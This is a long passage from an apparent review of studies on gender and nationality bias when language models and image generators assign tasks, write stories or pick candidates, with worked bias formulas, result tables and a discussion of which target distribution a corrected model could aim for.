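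Their Word Association Test adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into categories. The model gets a list of words in random order and has to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. Half the words belong to one theme, such as weddings, and half to another, such as the office. The score is

Bias = N(Julia, wedding) / N(Julia) + N(Ben, office) / N(Ben) − 1,

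where N(Julia, wedding) is the number of wedding words that the model gave to Julia, and N(Julia) is the number of words it gave to her altogether. The score is 1 if Julia gets all the wedding words and Ben all the office words, 0 if the themes are evenly mixed, and −1 if the stereotype is completely reversed.

In one test, GPT-4 had to match 14 school subjects with "girl" or "boy". It gave each seven. The girl's seven were biology, chemistry and five arts subjects, such as literature and music. The boy's were philosophy, history and five sciences. The bias score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43.

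Bai and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found significant biases for 19 of them. In a word test, the models tended to match women with home, the humanities and words for powerlessness. The models never refused the word test, but they refused about 20% of the questions about decisions.

The same model may pass a direct test partly because the test asks about one person at a time, so the model can approve everyone for every role without choosing between them. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether a female student should study each subject, it agreed 91% of the time for science and 100% of the time for humanities. The bias was stronger when it had to divide the two subjects between a woman and a man.

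To check whether the associations matter, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do the word test and then make a related decision in the same prompt, such as who should lead which workshop. Each one-point increase in the bias score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. Some of this link may come from the model staying consistent within one answer, since its word choices were already in its context when it made the decision. The researchers caution that the decision tasks closely mirror the word lists and may not represent ordinary use.

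The formula works well when a model divides words fairly evenly between the two names, but badly when the model has a strong male default like DeepL's. Suppose each theme has seven words and the model gives Ben all but one of the 14. If Julia's only word is about weddings, the score is 1/1 + 7/13 − 1, or 0.54. If it is about the office, the score is −0.54. If she gets no words, the formula divides by zero. Anyone who uses the test for tasks should report how many words each name received.

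(There is also a slip in one of the published examples. Julia gets three of seven wedding words, Ben gets six of seven office words, and the stated score is 0.29. The formula gives 0.35, because it divides by the number of words each person received, which is four for Julia and ten for Ben.)

The word lists in the original test cover broad themes such as career and family, but a researcher could replace them with tasks and describe both Julia and Ben as software engineers. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach in medicine. In one prompt, the model has to match words such as "leader" and "timid" with Jeffery or Anna. A second prompt describes both as surgeons on the same operation, and the model has to choose who takes the "confident" role and who takes the "submissive" one. This keeps the occupation fixed, but the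 roles describe traits rather than surgical tasks, so the result can't show who would get a real task.

Jia and colleagues found biased associations on average in all ten models they tested in 2025, including GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model that reasons before it answers. As in the earlier study, stronger associations were correlated with more stereotypical decisions.

### Bias before and after prompting

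These links between associations and decisions seem to conflict with the weak correlations found by comparing short tests with stories and personas. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found a much stronger relationship still. They argue that earlier researchers often missed it because they measured a model's underlying bias differently from its behaviour in use.

They tested two sizes of Llama 3, plus Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B, on WinoBias sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun. They first compared the probabilities each model assigned to the pronoun referring to one occupation or the other. Then they posed the same problem as a multiple-choice question, with or without three worked examples. In both cases, they measured an occupation's bias as the difference between how often the model chose it with a male pronoun and with a female one.

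Across the 40 occupations, the correlation between bias before and after prompting was at least 0.94 for every model. If a model matched carpenters with "he" and receptionists with "she" before prompting, it almost always did so afterwards. In similar tests with questions from BBQ, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age, but were as low as 0.42 for nationality.

The amount of bias can change even when the correlation is high. In Llama 3 70B, the average absolute bias fell from 22% to 10% when the researchers asked the multiple-choice question without examples, yet the correlation was 0.94. Correlation measures whether the occupations keep their relative positions, so it is exactly 1 if every occupation's bias score shifts by the same amount. Similarly, the developer's correction in the second worked example left the difference of 0.2 between the two tasks unchanged.

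The same happened with instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests. Sivakumar and colleagues found that Mistral 7B's average bias fell from 41% to 34% after this training, with a correlation of 0.99 between the versions before and after.

The findings of the two groups can both hold because they compare different things:

| | Lum and colleagues | Sivakumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
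| Items compared | Seven models | 40 occupations within each model |
| Text | A short phrase against a story, persona or exercise | The same sentences in both conditions |
| Measure | Word probabilities against counts of male and female texts | Choice between two occupations in both conditions |
| Correlation | −0.39 to 0.57 | 0.94 or more |

The ranking of occupations by bias within a model can stay nearly the same from one prompt to the next, even if a rival model is less biased in stories and more biased in personas. The occupation-level results for Llama-2 fall between the two sets of findings, with correlations for skew between 0.33 and 0.66. In that comparison, the researchers looked at occupations within one model but changed the text and the measure. These findings suggest that a short test can give a developer a rough idea of which occupations to check in a model, but is a poor way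 to choose between models.

Neither group varied the task while keeping the occupation fixed, and a strong correlation across occupations does not imply one across tasks. Suppose an occupation has two equally common tasks, and prompting changed a model's share of "he" from 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other to 0.5 for both. The occupation score would stay at 0.5 even though the task-level association had disappeared. A new task-level association could also appear without changing the occupation score. To find out whether a task-level association carries over from one use to another, a researcher would have to score each task separately in both uses.

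## Bias when models assign work to people

Researchers can test whether task-level associations affect a model's decisions by asking it to match people to tasks. These studies disagree about which tasks models give to women, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they compared.

### A score for dividing up tasks

In *Towards Implicit Bias Detection and Mitigation in Multi-Agent LLM Interactions*, Borah and Mihalcea (2024) had GPT-4 write 111 short scenarios set in homes, offices, hospitals, schools, politics, the law and various teams. Each scenario has three or four people and the same number of tasks. A scenario with two men and two women has two stereotypically male tasks and two stereotypically female ones.

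In one scenario, Rachel, Lily, Alex and James have to keep a school computer lab running. Fixing computers and providing technical support are the stereotypically male tasks, while managing the sign-in sheet and organising the lab schedule are the stereotypically female ones. The model gets everyone's name and sex but no information about their skills, so there is no good reason to prefer one assignment to another.

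An assignment scores 1 if it is stereotypical, −1 if it is anti-stereotypical and 0 if it is balanced. The bias score is the average:

Bias = (S − A) / N,

where S is the number of stereotypical assignments, A the number of anti-stereotypical ones and N the total. In the computer lab, each score could come about like this:

| Fixing computers | Technical support | Sign-in sheet | Lab schedule | Score |
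|---|---|---|---|---|
| James | Alex | Rachel | Lily | 1 |
| James | Rachel | Alex | Lily | 0 |
| Rachel | Lily | James | Alex | −1 |

Four people can divide four tasks, one each, in 24 ways. Four of these are stereotypical, four are anti-stereotypical and 16 are neutral, so a model that assigned the tasks at random would score 0 on average.

Some scenarios have three people, such as two women and one man, with two stereotypically female tasks and one stereotypically male task. If the man gets the male task, the assignment is stereotypical. If he gets a female task, the female tasks are split between a man and a woman, so the assignment counts as neutral. No assignment can be anti-stereotypical. A random model would give the man the male task a third of the time, so it would score 0.33. The chance level for the whole set is therefore between 0 and 0.33, depending on how many scenarios have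 three people.

Without any discussion, GPT-3.5 scored 0.52, GPT-4 scored 0.70 and Mistral 7B scored 0.49, all clearly above chance. GPT-4's assignments were 71% stereotypical, 28% neutral and 1% anti-stereotypical. All three models are now long out of date.

GPT-4's high score may partly reflect the fact that it invented the tasks it was tested on. Borah and Mihalcea prompted it to come up with traditionally male or female tasks, then had it assign those same tasks. They advise some scepticism about GPT-4's results for this reason. They also turned the scenarios into training data for correcting the bias.

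The score also describes a whole scenario, not a single task. It can show that the model gave the clerical work to the women in the computer lab, but not whether the model links women more strongly with the sign-in sheet than with the schedule.

### Discussion between copies of a model

Companies increasingly run several copies of a model together as agents, each doing part of the work. To see how this affects assignments, Borah and Mihalcea gave each character in a scenario its own copy of the model. Each agent first proposed an assignment without seeing the others' proposals. The agents then discussed them for two rounds, with prompts to argue for their own version but stay open to others and try to agree. Finally, each agent gave a new assignment.

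| Model | Single prompt, no discussion | Agents before discussion | Agents after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Bias rose during the discussion for all three models, though hardly at all for Mistral 7B. But GPT-4's assignments were still less stereotypical after several copies of it had discussed them than when it answered a single prompt.

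In another version, every agent received a private instruction to claim the same task. This mixed up the first proposals and lowered their scores to 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.25 for Mistral 7B. After the discussion, both models scored 0.57. Part of this larger rise probably occurred because the instruction lost its effect once the agents had to agree and could not all keep the same task.

In explaining their choices for a computer science project with two male and two female students, the agents described the men as logical and technically skilled and the women as creative and organised, although the prompt had called all four "bright" and told the agents nothing else about them. When they had to pick a leader, the GPT-4 agents chose a man every time and the other two models did so 60% of the time. The same assumptions could also count against men. When asked who was to blame for a missed deadline,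 the agents picked a man in 70% to 80% of cases, mostly because they supposed he had been doing the most important and time-consuming part. These percentages come from only five runs of each exercise.

### Picking six developers out of ten

Invented people with no listed skills are easy to compare, but a real manager would know more about the team. Parziale and colleagues therefore used 1,000 real profiles from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each gave the developer's pronouns, country and short biography. The researchers sorted them into 100 groups of ten, with two people each from the United States, Brazil, India, the United Kingdom and Nigeria.

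GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku each had to choose six people from every group and give each person one of the 56 tasks that Treude and Hata had used. Each model did this ten times per group, which produced 3,000 team decisions and about 18,000 task assignments and cost around $30 in total.

The researchers grouped the tasks into categories such as coding, requirements and clerical work. They then estimated how pronouns and country affected the category a person received, while adjusting for features of the biography such as its length, the programming languages it mentioned and any academic degrees. They report the results as relative risk ratios. For people with she/her pronouns and a category k, the ratio is

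RRR = [P(k | she) / P(coding | she)] / [P(k | he) / P(coding | he)],

with the other features held equal. A ratio of 1 means that pronouns make no difference to how often the model chooses k relative to coding.

Suppose a model assigns requirements work to 20% of he/him developers and coding to 40%, so requirements work is half as common as coding. With a ratio of 0.46, requirements work would be only 0.23 times as common as coding among similar she/her developers. If the model assigned coding to 40% of these developers too, it would assign requirements work to about 9%.

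The table shows the ratios for she/her pronouns. A dash means that the result was not statistically significant.

| Category, compared with coding | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Organisational | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Information-seeking | – | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Clerical | – | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Supportive | – | 0.16 | – |
| General software | – | – | 2.22 |

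These figures fit poorly with Parziale and colleagues' conclusion that the models "disproportionately assigned" people with she/her pronouns to clerical, communicative or supportive tasks, and sent men to technical ones. DeepSeek gave she/her developers less clerical and supportive work relative to coding, and Claude gave them less clerical work.

If anything, DeepSeek seems to have given women more of the coding. Each team member gets exactly one task, so if most other categories become rarer relative to coding, coding must become more common unless a remaining category grows enough to offset this. For example, if half the he/him developers got coding and the ratio for every other category was 0.2, 83% of similar she/her developers would get coding.

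The results support part of the conclusion. All three models gave she/her developers less organisational work relative to coding, which fits the claim that leadership goes to men more often. In a follow-up comparison, Claude also gave she/her developers more communicative work relative to intellectual work.

In this study, all three models gave women less requirements work relative to coding, even though eliciting requirements was the task with the weakest preference for "he" in the translation study. The list of tasks puts eliciting requirements in the intellectual category rather than the requirements one, but Claude's ratio for intellectual tasks was also low, at 0.12.

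The study can't show who got the testing, because testing belongs to the coding category, which is the baseline for every ratio. A model could give all the testing to women and all the bug fixing to men without changing any figure in the table. The models chose individual tasks, so the data could show such a split, but averaging over categories hides it.

### Selection and rare groups

Being left off the team matters more than getting an unwanted task, and here too the results differ from the summary. In the summary, Parziale and colleagues report that people with she/her pronouns and people from Nigeria were less likely to be selected. With GPT-4o-mini, she/her developers had 0.79 times the odds of he/him developers, but the other two models showed no significant difference. Nigerians had about 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of Americans in all three models. People with they/them pronouns had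 the clearest disadvantage, with less than a fifth of the odds of he/him developers in every model.

Some of the most striking estimates are too unstable to use. With GPT-4o-mini, people with he/they pronouns appear 30 times as likely as people with he/him pronouns to get clerical work rather than coding, and with DeepSeek, those with they/them pronouns appear 48 times as likely to get tasks in the "software" category. Such figures can come from a handful of people. In the selection results, one odds ratio for a rare group is about 72,000, with a confidence interval from zero to infinity. Parziale and colleagues warn that rare groups can produce unreliable estimates, but they kept these groups so that the data would reflect the real population.

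Even the results for larger groups are probably less certain than they look. The analysis treated each decision as independent, although every model assigned tasks to the same ten people ten times. If a model gives someone the same task in all ten runs, the other nine runs add little information to the first.

The profiles also belong to real people, who differ in ways the adjustments may not capture. For example, if women describe their technical work in different terms from men, a model might respond to the wording rather than the pronouns. The surest way to rule this out is to keep the profile the same and change only the name.

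### Assigning students to four teams

Entezami and colleagues had a model assign invented computer science students to teams. They used 140 names common in seven countries, half male and half female. Each class had 28 students, and the model had to put exactly seven into each of four teams: core development, interface design, databases and quality assurance. The prompt told it to place students where they could contribute most.

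In one version, the model saw only the names. A second version added each student's year of study, and a third added a description of skills. The researchers rearranged the names between versions of a class so that no name appeared twice with the same qualifications, and they shuffled the order of students in every run. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each made 11,200 assignments, including 1,400 based on names alone.

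The table gives odds ratios for men compared with women. For GPT-4.1 and interface design, the ratio is 0.12. This means that if women were equally likely to be assigned to interface design and core development, only about 11% of the men assigned to those two teams would be in interface design.

| Information about students | Team, compared with core development | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
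|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | Interface design | 0.12 | below 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Name only | Quality assurance | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Name and year | Interface design | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Name and year | Quality assurance | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Name and skills | Interface design | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Name and skills | Quality assurance | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

(For the version with skills, Entezami and colleagues give the odds of core development over the other team. The figures here are the inverse, so that all rows run in the same direction.)

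When the model was given only names, the differences were very large. It had to fill all four teams and had nothing else to go on, so even a slight preference could decide every place. An odds ratio near zero therefore shows that the model sorted consistently by name, but not how much a name would count against a real difference in ability.

Nationality also affected assignments. When given only names, GPT-5.2 had 75 times the odds of putting a student with a Nigerian name in quality assurance rather than core development, compared with a student with a Chinese name. For South Korean names, the odds of being assigned to interface design rather than core development were 20 times as high. These ratios are uncertain because there were only 20 names per country, but the other two models showed bias in the same direction in both cases.

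### What year of study and skills change

Adding the year of study reduced most of the gaps between men and women, but they remained large. The year had a far stronger effect. With GPT-5.2, the odds of going to interface design rather than core development were 0.004 times as high for final-year students as for first-year students, and the ratio was even lower with the other two models. Final-year students were also much less likely to go to quality assurance than to core development.

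The models placed beginners in interface design and quality assurance and advanced students in core development. When given only names, they tended to place women in the same two teams as beginners, which suggests that women got the work the models ranked lower. Entezami and colleagues point out that interface design isn't necessarily easier than core development, so the ranking itself may also be biased.

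For the version with skills, the researchers used job advertisements to write six kinds of profile, each a good match for exactly two teams. For example, a student who knew Java and C++ and had experience of automated testing would suit both core development and quality assurance. The models chose one of the two suitable teams 99.2% of the time, so they clearly used the skills in the profiles.

A gap between men and women remained in the choice between core development and interface design. If women whose skills fit both teams split evenly between them, the odds ratio for GPT-5.2 implies that about 74% of men with the same skills would go to core development. No student could detect this from their own placement, since either team would be a reasonable choice. An instructor would have to compare many placements to find it.

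Specifying students' skills also removed most of the differences between nationalities, but GPT-4.1 still favoured quality assurance over core development for students with Nigerian names whose skills fitted both roles.

Replacing the names with numbers would not be enough to hide gender in profiles like the ones in this experiment, because the sample descriptions of skills also contain "he" or "she". The gap in this version therefore reflects names and pronouns together.

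### Why testing can look both male and female

DeepL always wrote "he" for the engineer who tests, yet all three models in the student experiment favoured women for quality assurance over core development. In the prompt, the quality assurance team checks code quality, performs testing and assesses reliability. The two results are compatible because the translation test counted how often a tester is "he", while the assignment test measured whether women are more likely to get testing than some other task.

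A model can have a strong male default for testing and still favour women for it over core development. Suppose it uses "he" for 99% of core developers and 90% of testers. Women then make up 1% of the core developers and 10% of the testers. If the model writes about both equally often, the odds ratio for men is

(0.90 / 0.99) / (0.10 / 0.01) ≈ 0.09,

which is close to GPT-5.2's 0.07 for quality assurance. In the classroom, half the students had female names and everyone needed a place, so a male default could not show up at all. Only the differences between teams remained.

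This can't explain everything, because in the translation study "tests" came back with "he" more often than the average task did. The two studies also used different kinds of system and different wording, and "she tests" may suggest different work from "quality assurance".

In the student experiment too, the direction of the bias depended on the comparison. The models favoured women for quality assurance when the alternative was core development, but men when it was interface design. With names only, the figures for GPT-4.1 imply that men's odds of being assigned to quality assurance rather than interface design were about twice women's (0.23 / 0.12). GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 also favoured men for quality assurance when placing students whose skills fitted both quality assurance and interface design.

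A developer who had seen only the translation result might try to weaken the link between testing and men by steering more testing to women. In a model that assigns student teams, this would widen the existing gender gap between quality assurance and core development.

### Lone testers in pictures

Entezami and colleagues also tested two image generators, GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4. They took 25 prompts from the lecture topics of university software courses and generated ten images per prompt with each model, 500 in all. The table covers images that show one person.

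| Topic | GPT Image 2 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 10 men, 0 women | 8 men, 0 women, 1 unclear |
| Debugging | 20 men, 0 women | 18 men, 1 woman, 1 unclear |
| Programming alone | 64 men, 0 women | 45 men, 0 women, 3 unclear |
| User interfaces | 11 men, 9 women | 8 men, 4 women, 3 unclear |

In the images, testing is male again. An image of one person doesn't require the model to divide work between men and women, so a male default can appear, as it did in the translations. User interfaces have the highest share of women of the four topics, which agrees with the team assignments. Only testing ranks so differently in the images and the team assignments.

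Some topics had so few images that a single prompt could determine the result. For pictures of someone using AI, GPT Image 2 produced ten men and Imagen 4 produced ten women.

The imbalance was much smaller in pictures of groups, which can include both men and women. GPT Image 2 showed 42 men and 44 women in its images about management, and 114 men and 105 women in those about programming together. Imagen 4 still showed more men than women in both sets.

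### Direct answers and stories

A model's direct answers about who does a task may also be a poor guide to whom it picks for that task in a story. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), using 12 occupations and ten household activities, such as caring for elderly relatives and shopping for groceries. The household activities are closer to tasks than to jobs, although the study did not involve dividing them among real people.

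They asked eight models who typically does each activity in the United States, India, Kenya or Nigeria. They also had the models write scripts and other media about a person from that country doing it, without mentioning the person's sex in the request. Direct answers were scored from −2 for "almost always men" to +2 for "almost always women". Each written piece scored −2 if the main character was male, +2 if female, and 0 if the sex was unclear or there was no single main character.

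On average, the scores in stories were 0.72 points further towards men, after adjusting for the model, activity and country. The stories leaned more male than the direct answers for 15 of the 22 roles. These are some of the average scores:

| Activity or occupation | Direct answer | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Playing with children | +1.31 | −0.52 |
| Shopping for groceries | +1.57 | −0.01 |
| Caring for elderly relatives | +1.58 | +0.28 |
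| Waiter or bartender | −0.54 | −1.39 |
| Engineer | −1.27 | −1.05 |
| Being the main authority at home | −1.02 | −0.81 |
| Legislator | −1.44 | −0.66 |

In the models' descriptions, women usually play with the children, but in their stories it was more often a man. All six household activities described as women's work moved towards men in the stories, while the four described as men's work, including earning money and making large purchases, moved slightly towards women. The stories reversed or weakened many of the stereotypes about housework, but they also put more men in the main role overall.

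The largest shift was for cooks, but that figure is unreliable because the Yoruba translation confused "cook" with "police officer". The two scales also differ, since a direct answer can be "most often women" while a main character is either a woman or not. When Kazemi and colleagues reduced the direct-answer scale to three points to match the stories, about 75% of the overall shift remained.

Kazemi and colleagues surveyed 695 adults in the four countries, though only 30 in the United States, to see whether the models' direct answers or their stories were closer to what people believe. The direct answers followed the survey fairly closely, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five models that developers had not adapted to a particular country. In the stories, the correlation fell by about 0.23 on average across all eight models, and the share of men was higher than in the survey for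 19 of the 22 roles. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from films and television, where about three quarters of characters are men, but they did not trace it to particular training texts.

One model, UlizaLlama3, moved the other way and leaned slightly more towards women in its stories than in its direct answers. Its developers had fine-tuned this Swahili model mainly on conversations with pregnant women and new mothers. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it fits the idea that training text affects whom a model puts in a story.

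The language of the prompt also made a large difference. For Indian characters, men's share rose from 51% in direct answers to 84% in stories with Hindi prompts, but only from 47% to 51% with English prompts. Yoruba and Swahili prompts also produced clear shifts towards men, while Hausa prompts did not. With English prompts, the shift was not significant for India, Kenya or Nigeria, so a developer who tested only in English could easily have missed the shifts in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili.

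## What a corrected model should output

Before correcting a model, a developer has to decide what it should output. For a task such as interface design, the target might be equal numbers of women and men, the same shares as in the real workforce, no guess about gender, or a choice based only on people's qualifications. Each target has a good argument for it, and the targets often conflict.

### Four possible targets

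Equal shares are easy to check and need no outside data. They also stop a model from repeating the past division of work as if it were a rule. But they cause problems when the people available are not split equally between women and men. Suppose a firm has 40 software engineers, 8 of them women, and needs 10 of the 40 to design an interface. If a model picks five women and five men, 63% of the women get this task but only 16% of the men. That leaves three women among the 30 engineers who do everything else. If each engineer does one task, this firm can't have equal shares in every task.

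A model that matches labour statistics describes the workforce accurately. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025) argue in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* that models which depart from reality are likely to mislead people, and that equality is the wrong aim in parts of medicine, where biological risks differ by sex. But labour statistics also reflect past discrimination, and a model that used them to assign work would help preserve it.

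The student experiment by Entezami and colleagues shows how this could happen. When GPT-4.1 saw only names, men's odds of being assigned to quality assurance rather than core development were 0.23 times women's. The 2025 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics imply almost the same ratio, 0.25, for working as a software tester rather than a software developer. Measured against labour statistics, GPT-4.1 would therefore score as nearly perfect, even though it was sorting students by their names.

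If a model doesn't guess gender, it can't guess wrong, and nobody has to decide what the right share of each gender would be. Avoiding a guess is harder in gendered languages such as Spanish, and in a portrait of one person. A model that never mentions gender will also never write a story about a woman who tests software.

Choosing people only by their qualifications treats them as individuals and fits US federal law, which generally prohibits sex discrimination. However, the model needs information about what people can do, and this approach doesn't determine whom to choose when two candidates are equally qualified. Past assignments also shape skills, as with McKenna's pink tasks, so a model that considers only portfolios will keep giving the same people the same work.

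### Interface design under each target

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, women made up 57.0% of web and digital interface designers and 20.3% of software developers in 2025. The table applies the targets to 100 short stories about a software engineer designing an interface, and to the firm that needs ten interface designers. It assumes the firm's ten best portfolios belong to three women and seven men.

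| Target | 100 stories | Ten engineers at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 women, 50 men | 5 women, 5 men |
| Labour statistics for interface designers | 57 women, 43 men | 6 women, 4 men |
| Labour statistics for software developers | 20 women, 80 men | 2 women, 8 men |
| No guess about gender | Gender never stated | No fixed split |
| Qualifications only | No answer, as there are no candidates | 3 women, 7 men |

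Labour statistics give two answers because they count people by occupation, and a software engineer who designs an interface could belong to either group. The estimates are also uncertain for small occupations. Data USA's *Web and digital interface designers* puts women's share at 48.2% for 2024, with an implied error of about five points either way. A developer using that figure would aim for slightly more men than women, while one using the Bureau's figure would aim for slightly more women.

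### How the target changes the bias score

Shrestha and Srinivasan define bias as the distance between a model's output and whatever distribution the developer wants. For each profession, they calculate

D = ½ Σ p(g) log [p(g) / q(g)],

where p(g) is the desired share of gender g and q(g) is the model's share. Suppose a model's output for software developers is half women and half men. D is 0 if the target is equal shares, but about 0.09 if the target is the real workforce.

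When this score was averaged over many professions, the tested Llama and Qwen chat models showed no bias relative to the equal target but notable bias relative to the real one. The near-parity may come partly from the method, which compares how well a model predicts whole sentences, since swapping one gendered word may change that very little.

Even when labour statistics are the agreed target, studies differ on which way a correction should go. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that women are 21% of US software developers but only 8% of those in a model's uncorrected output. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) examined personas that models invented for 41 occupations and found a higher share of women among software developers and engineers than in the same jobs in the real workforce.

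### Which target suits which use

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) distinguishes between questions of fact, questions of value, and prompts that don't specify whether the output should show the world as it is or as it should be. This distinction helps in choosing a target output that suits each use.

A question such as "Are most interface designers women?" is factual, so the answer should match labour statistics and cite their year and source. A model that had learned to answer "equal numbers" for every occupation would be wrong about software developers.

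Staffing requires a value judgment about what counts as a fair reason for giving a person a task. Qualifications are the most defensible basis when the model has information about them. If it has only names, it should request more information or choose at random. A manager may also want to rotate unpopular tasks so that the same people don't always get them, but the manager should make that decision and state it openly.

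In translation, the model should keep a person's gender if the text states it and not guess if it doesn't. Wang and colleagues point to the practice of offering several versions. The Turkish "o bir doktor", for example, can become both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor", and the user picks one. This works for a single sentence but would be tiresome in a long document, where "they" may be better in English.

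Stories are the hardest case, since the prompt rarely says what the writer wants. Equal shares of women and men are a reasonable default for a model that writes thousands of stories, though no single reader would see the balance. Someone writing a realistic training exercise might prefer shares that match labour statistics. Equal shares can be achieved within individual occupations. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025), a corrected Claude model wrote exactly 12 stories about women and 12 about men for each of 21 occupations, out of 25 tested.

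The same chat model may handle all four uses, so a correction that sets a single share for interface designers across all of them would improve some answers and worsen others.

### What happens when the target is left vague

Developers and users often ask only for less bias. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as unfair. They wrote questions whose right answers depend on a real or relevant difference between groups. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, which scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two existing fairness tests, rarely scored above 0.75 on the new questions.

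Telling models to be unbiased generally made their answers to questions about how groups differ worse. A model might correctly answer that women were over-represented in an occupation but, when told to be fair, answer that neither sex was. The instruction did not specify a kind of fairness, and the model defaulted to treating both groups alike.

More recent models still tend to do this. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Kimi-K2.6, on the value questions from the same set. Having each model decide whether a group difference mattered in the situation before it answered gave the best score for recognising relevant differences in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. Sometimes, though, correcting a model's first decision did not improve its final answer.

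Generated stories show another result of leaving the target unstated. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models for the opening of a story about a person in each of 106 occupations, including the main character's full name. Each model wrote 75 stories per occupation. Women were at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, and men in only 5. Every model produced fewer men on average than would be expected from US labour statistics.

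The order of the occupations remained stereotypical. Chen and colleagues compared it with labour statistics and with ratings from a 2003 study of how strongly people associate each job with men or women. All ten models' orderings were closer to the ratings, though sometimes only very slightly. For GPT-4o, the correlations imply that about 78% of pairs of occupations were in the same order as in the ratings, against 77% for the labour statistics. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were about 73% and 67%. Adding women to every occupation, as the uniform correction in the second worked example does, can leave the stereotypical order in place.

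Chen and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected when they trained the models to be helpful and harmless. As evidence, they note that 82% of the main characters in stories by GPT-2 XL, which had no such training, were men. But GPT-2 is also much older and learned from different text.

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed one model, OLMo 3 7B, through its training. They collected stories about workers in 15 occupations from the original model and from the versions produced by each of three further training stages. Compared with the original, the odds of a female character were 2.3 times as high after the first stage, 2.8 times after the second and 3.1 times after the third. If half the original model's characters had been women, the final increase would have raised their share to about 76%. Carpenters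 were still the least likely to be women and secretaries the most likely.

The training data for the first of these stages doesn't explain the increase. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Part of the first increase may come from the prompts, because the original model had to continue a first-person description, whereas the later versions followed an instruction. The excess of women may also be limited to certain prompts or languages. The stories that Kazemi and colleagues collected leaned towards men, most clearly in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili.

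A reversed preference can also appear when a model has to choose between people. In *Hire Me or Not?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave models pairs of names, such as Andrew and Shirley, and 62 occupations. They first asked whether each person had certain skills, using descriptions from O*NET, a US database of occupations, and then whether each was qualified and which was more qualified. For cases where the model called neither person qualified but still picked one, they subtracted the rate of picking the man from the rate of picking the woman.

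| Occupation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | +0.32 | +0.38 |
| Driver | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| Pilot | −0.66 | +0.20 |

GPT-4o-mini favoured women in every occupation where the gap was large. The prompt gave only the candidates' names, so the model had to invent their skills to choose between them, and declining would have been the best answer. It answered "unknown" only 9% of the time when the other options were the two names. When the researchers added "both" and "neither", it avoided choosing one person about 76% of the time. Whether a model guesses can therefore depend on how many ways of declining the prompt offers.

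### Equal callbacks, different jobs

In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) tested which gender differences remain after a model recommends women and men equally often. Using 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government website, they asked six open models which of two equally qualified candidates to interview, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X". The share of recommendations that went to women ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma 2. Reversing the order of the names raised Ministral's figure to 99.9%, so its answers were little evidence of a general preference for women or men. Llama 3.1's figure stayed at 41% after the same change.

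The researchers then used each model's probability of choosing the woman. They set a threshold for each model so that exactly half of its recommendations went to women, and measured how differently it distributed women and men across occupations, with the same kind of formula that Gao and Kreiss used for pronouns:

D = ½ Σ |F(o)/F − M(o)/M|

F(o) is the number of women recommended in occupation o, and F is the total number of women recommended. M(o) and M are the corresponding numbers for men. D ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. The formula would work equally well for tasks. If a model gave interface design to 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, and core development to everyone else, D would be 0.2, even though the model had placed equal numbers of women and men overall.

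The table shows the results with equal callbacks. The pay column, converted from the study's log scale, compares advertised pay in jobs where the model recommended women with advertised pay in jobs where it recommended men.

| Model | Job segregation (D) | Pay in women's jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 | 0.21 | 9% lower |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.21 | 13% lower |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.25 | 9% lower |
| Llama 3 | 0.32 | 16% higher |
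| Ministral | 0.33 | 57% lower |
| Gemma 2 | 0.38 | 48% lower |

Only about a third of the advertisements gave a salary, and the figures for Ministral are doubtful because the order of the names affected that model so much. Still, every model sorted women and men into different jobs after the correction, and five of the six put women in lower-paid ones.

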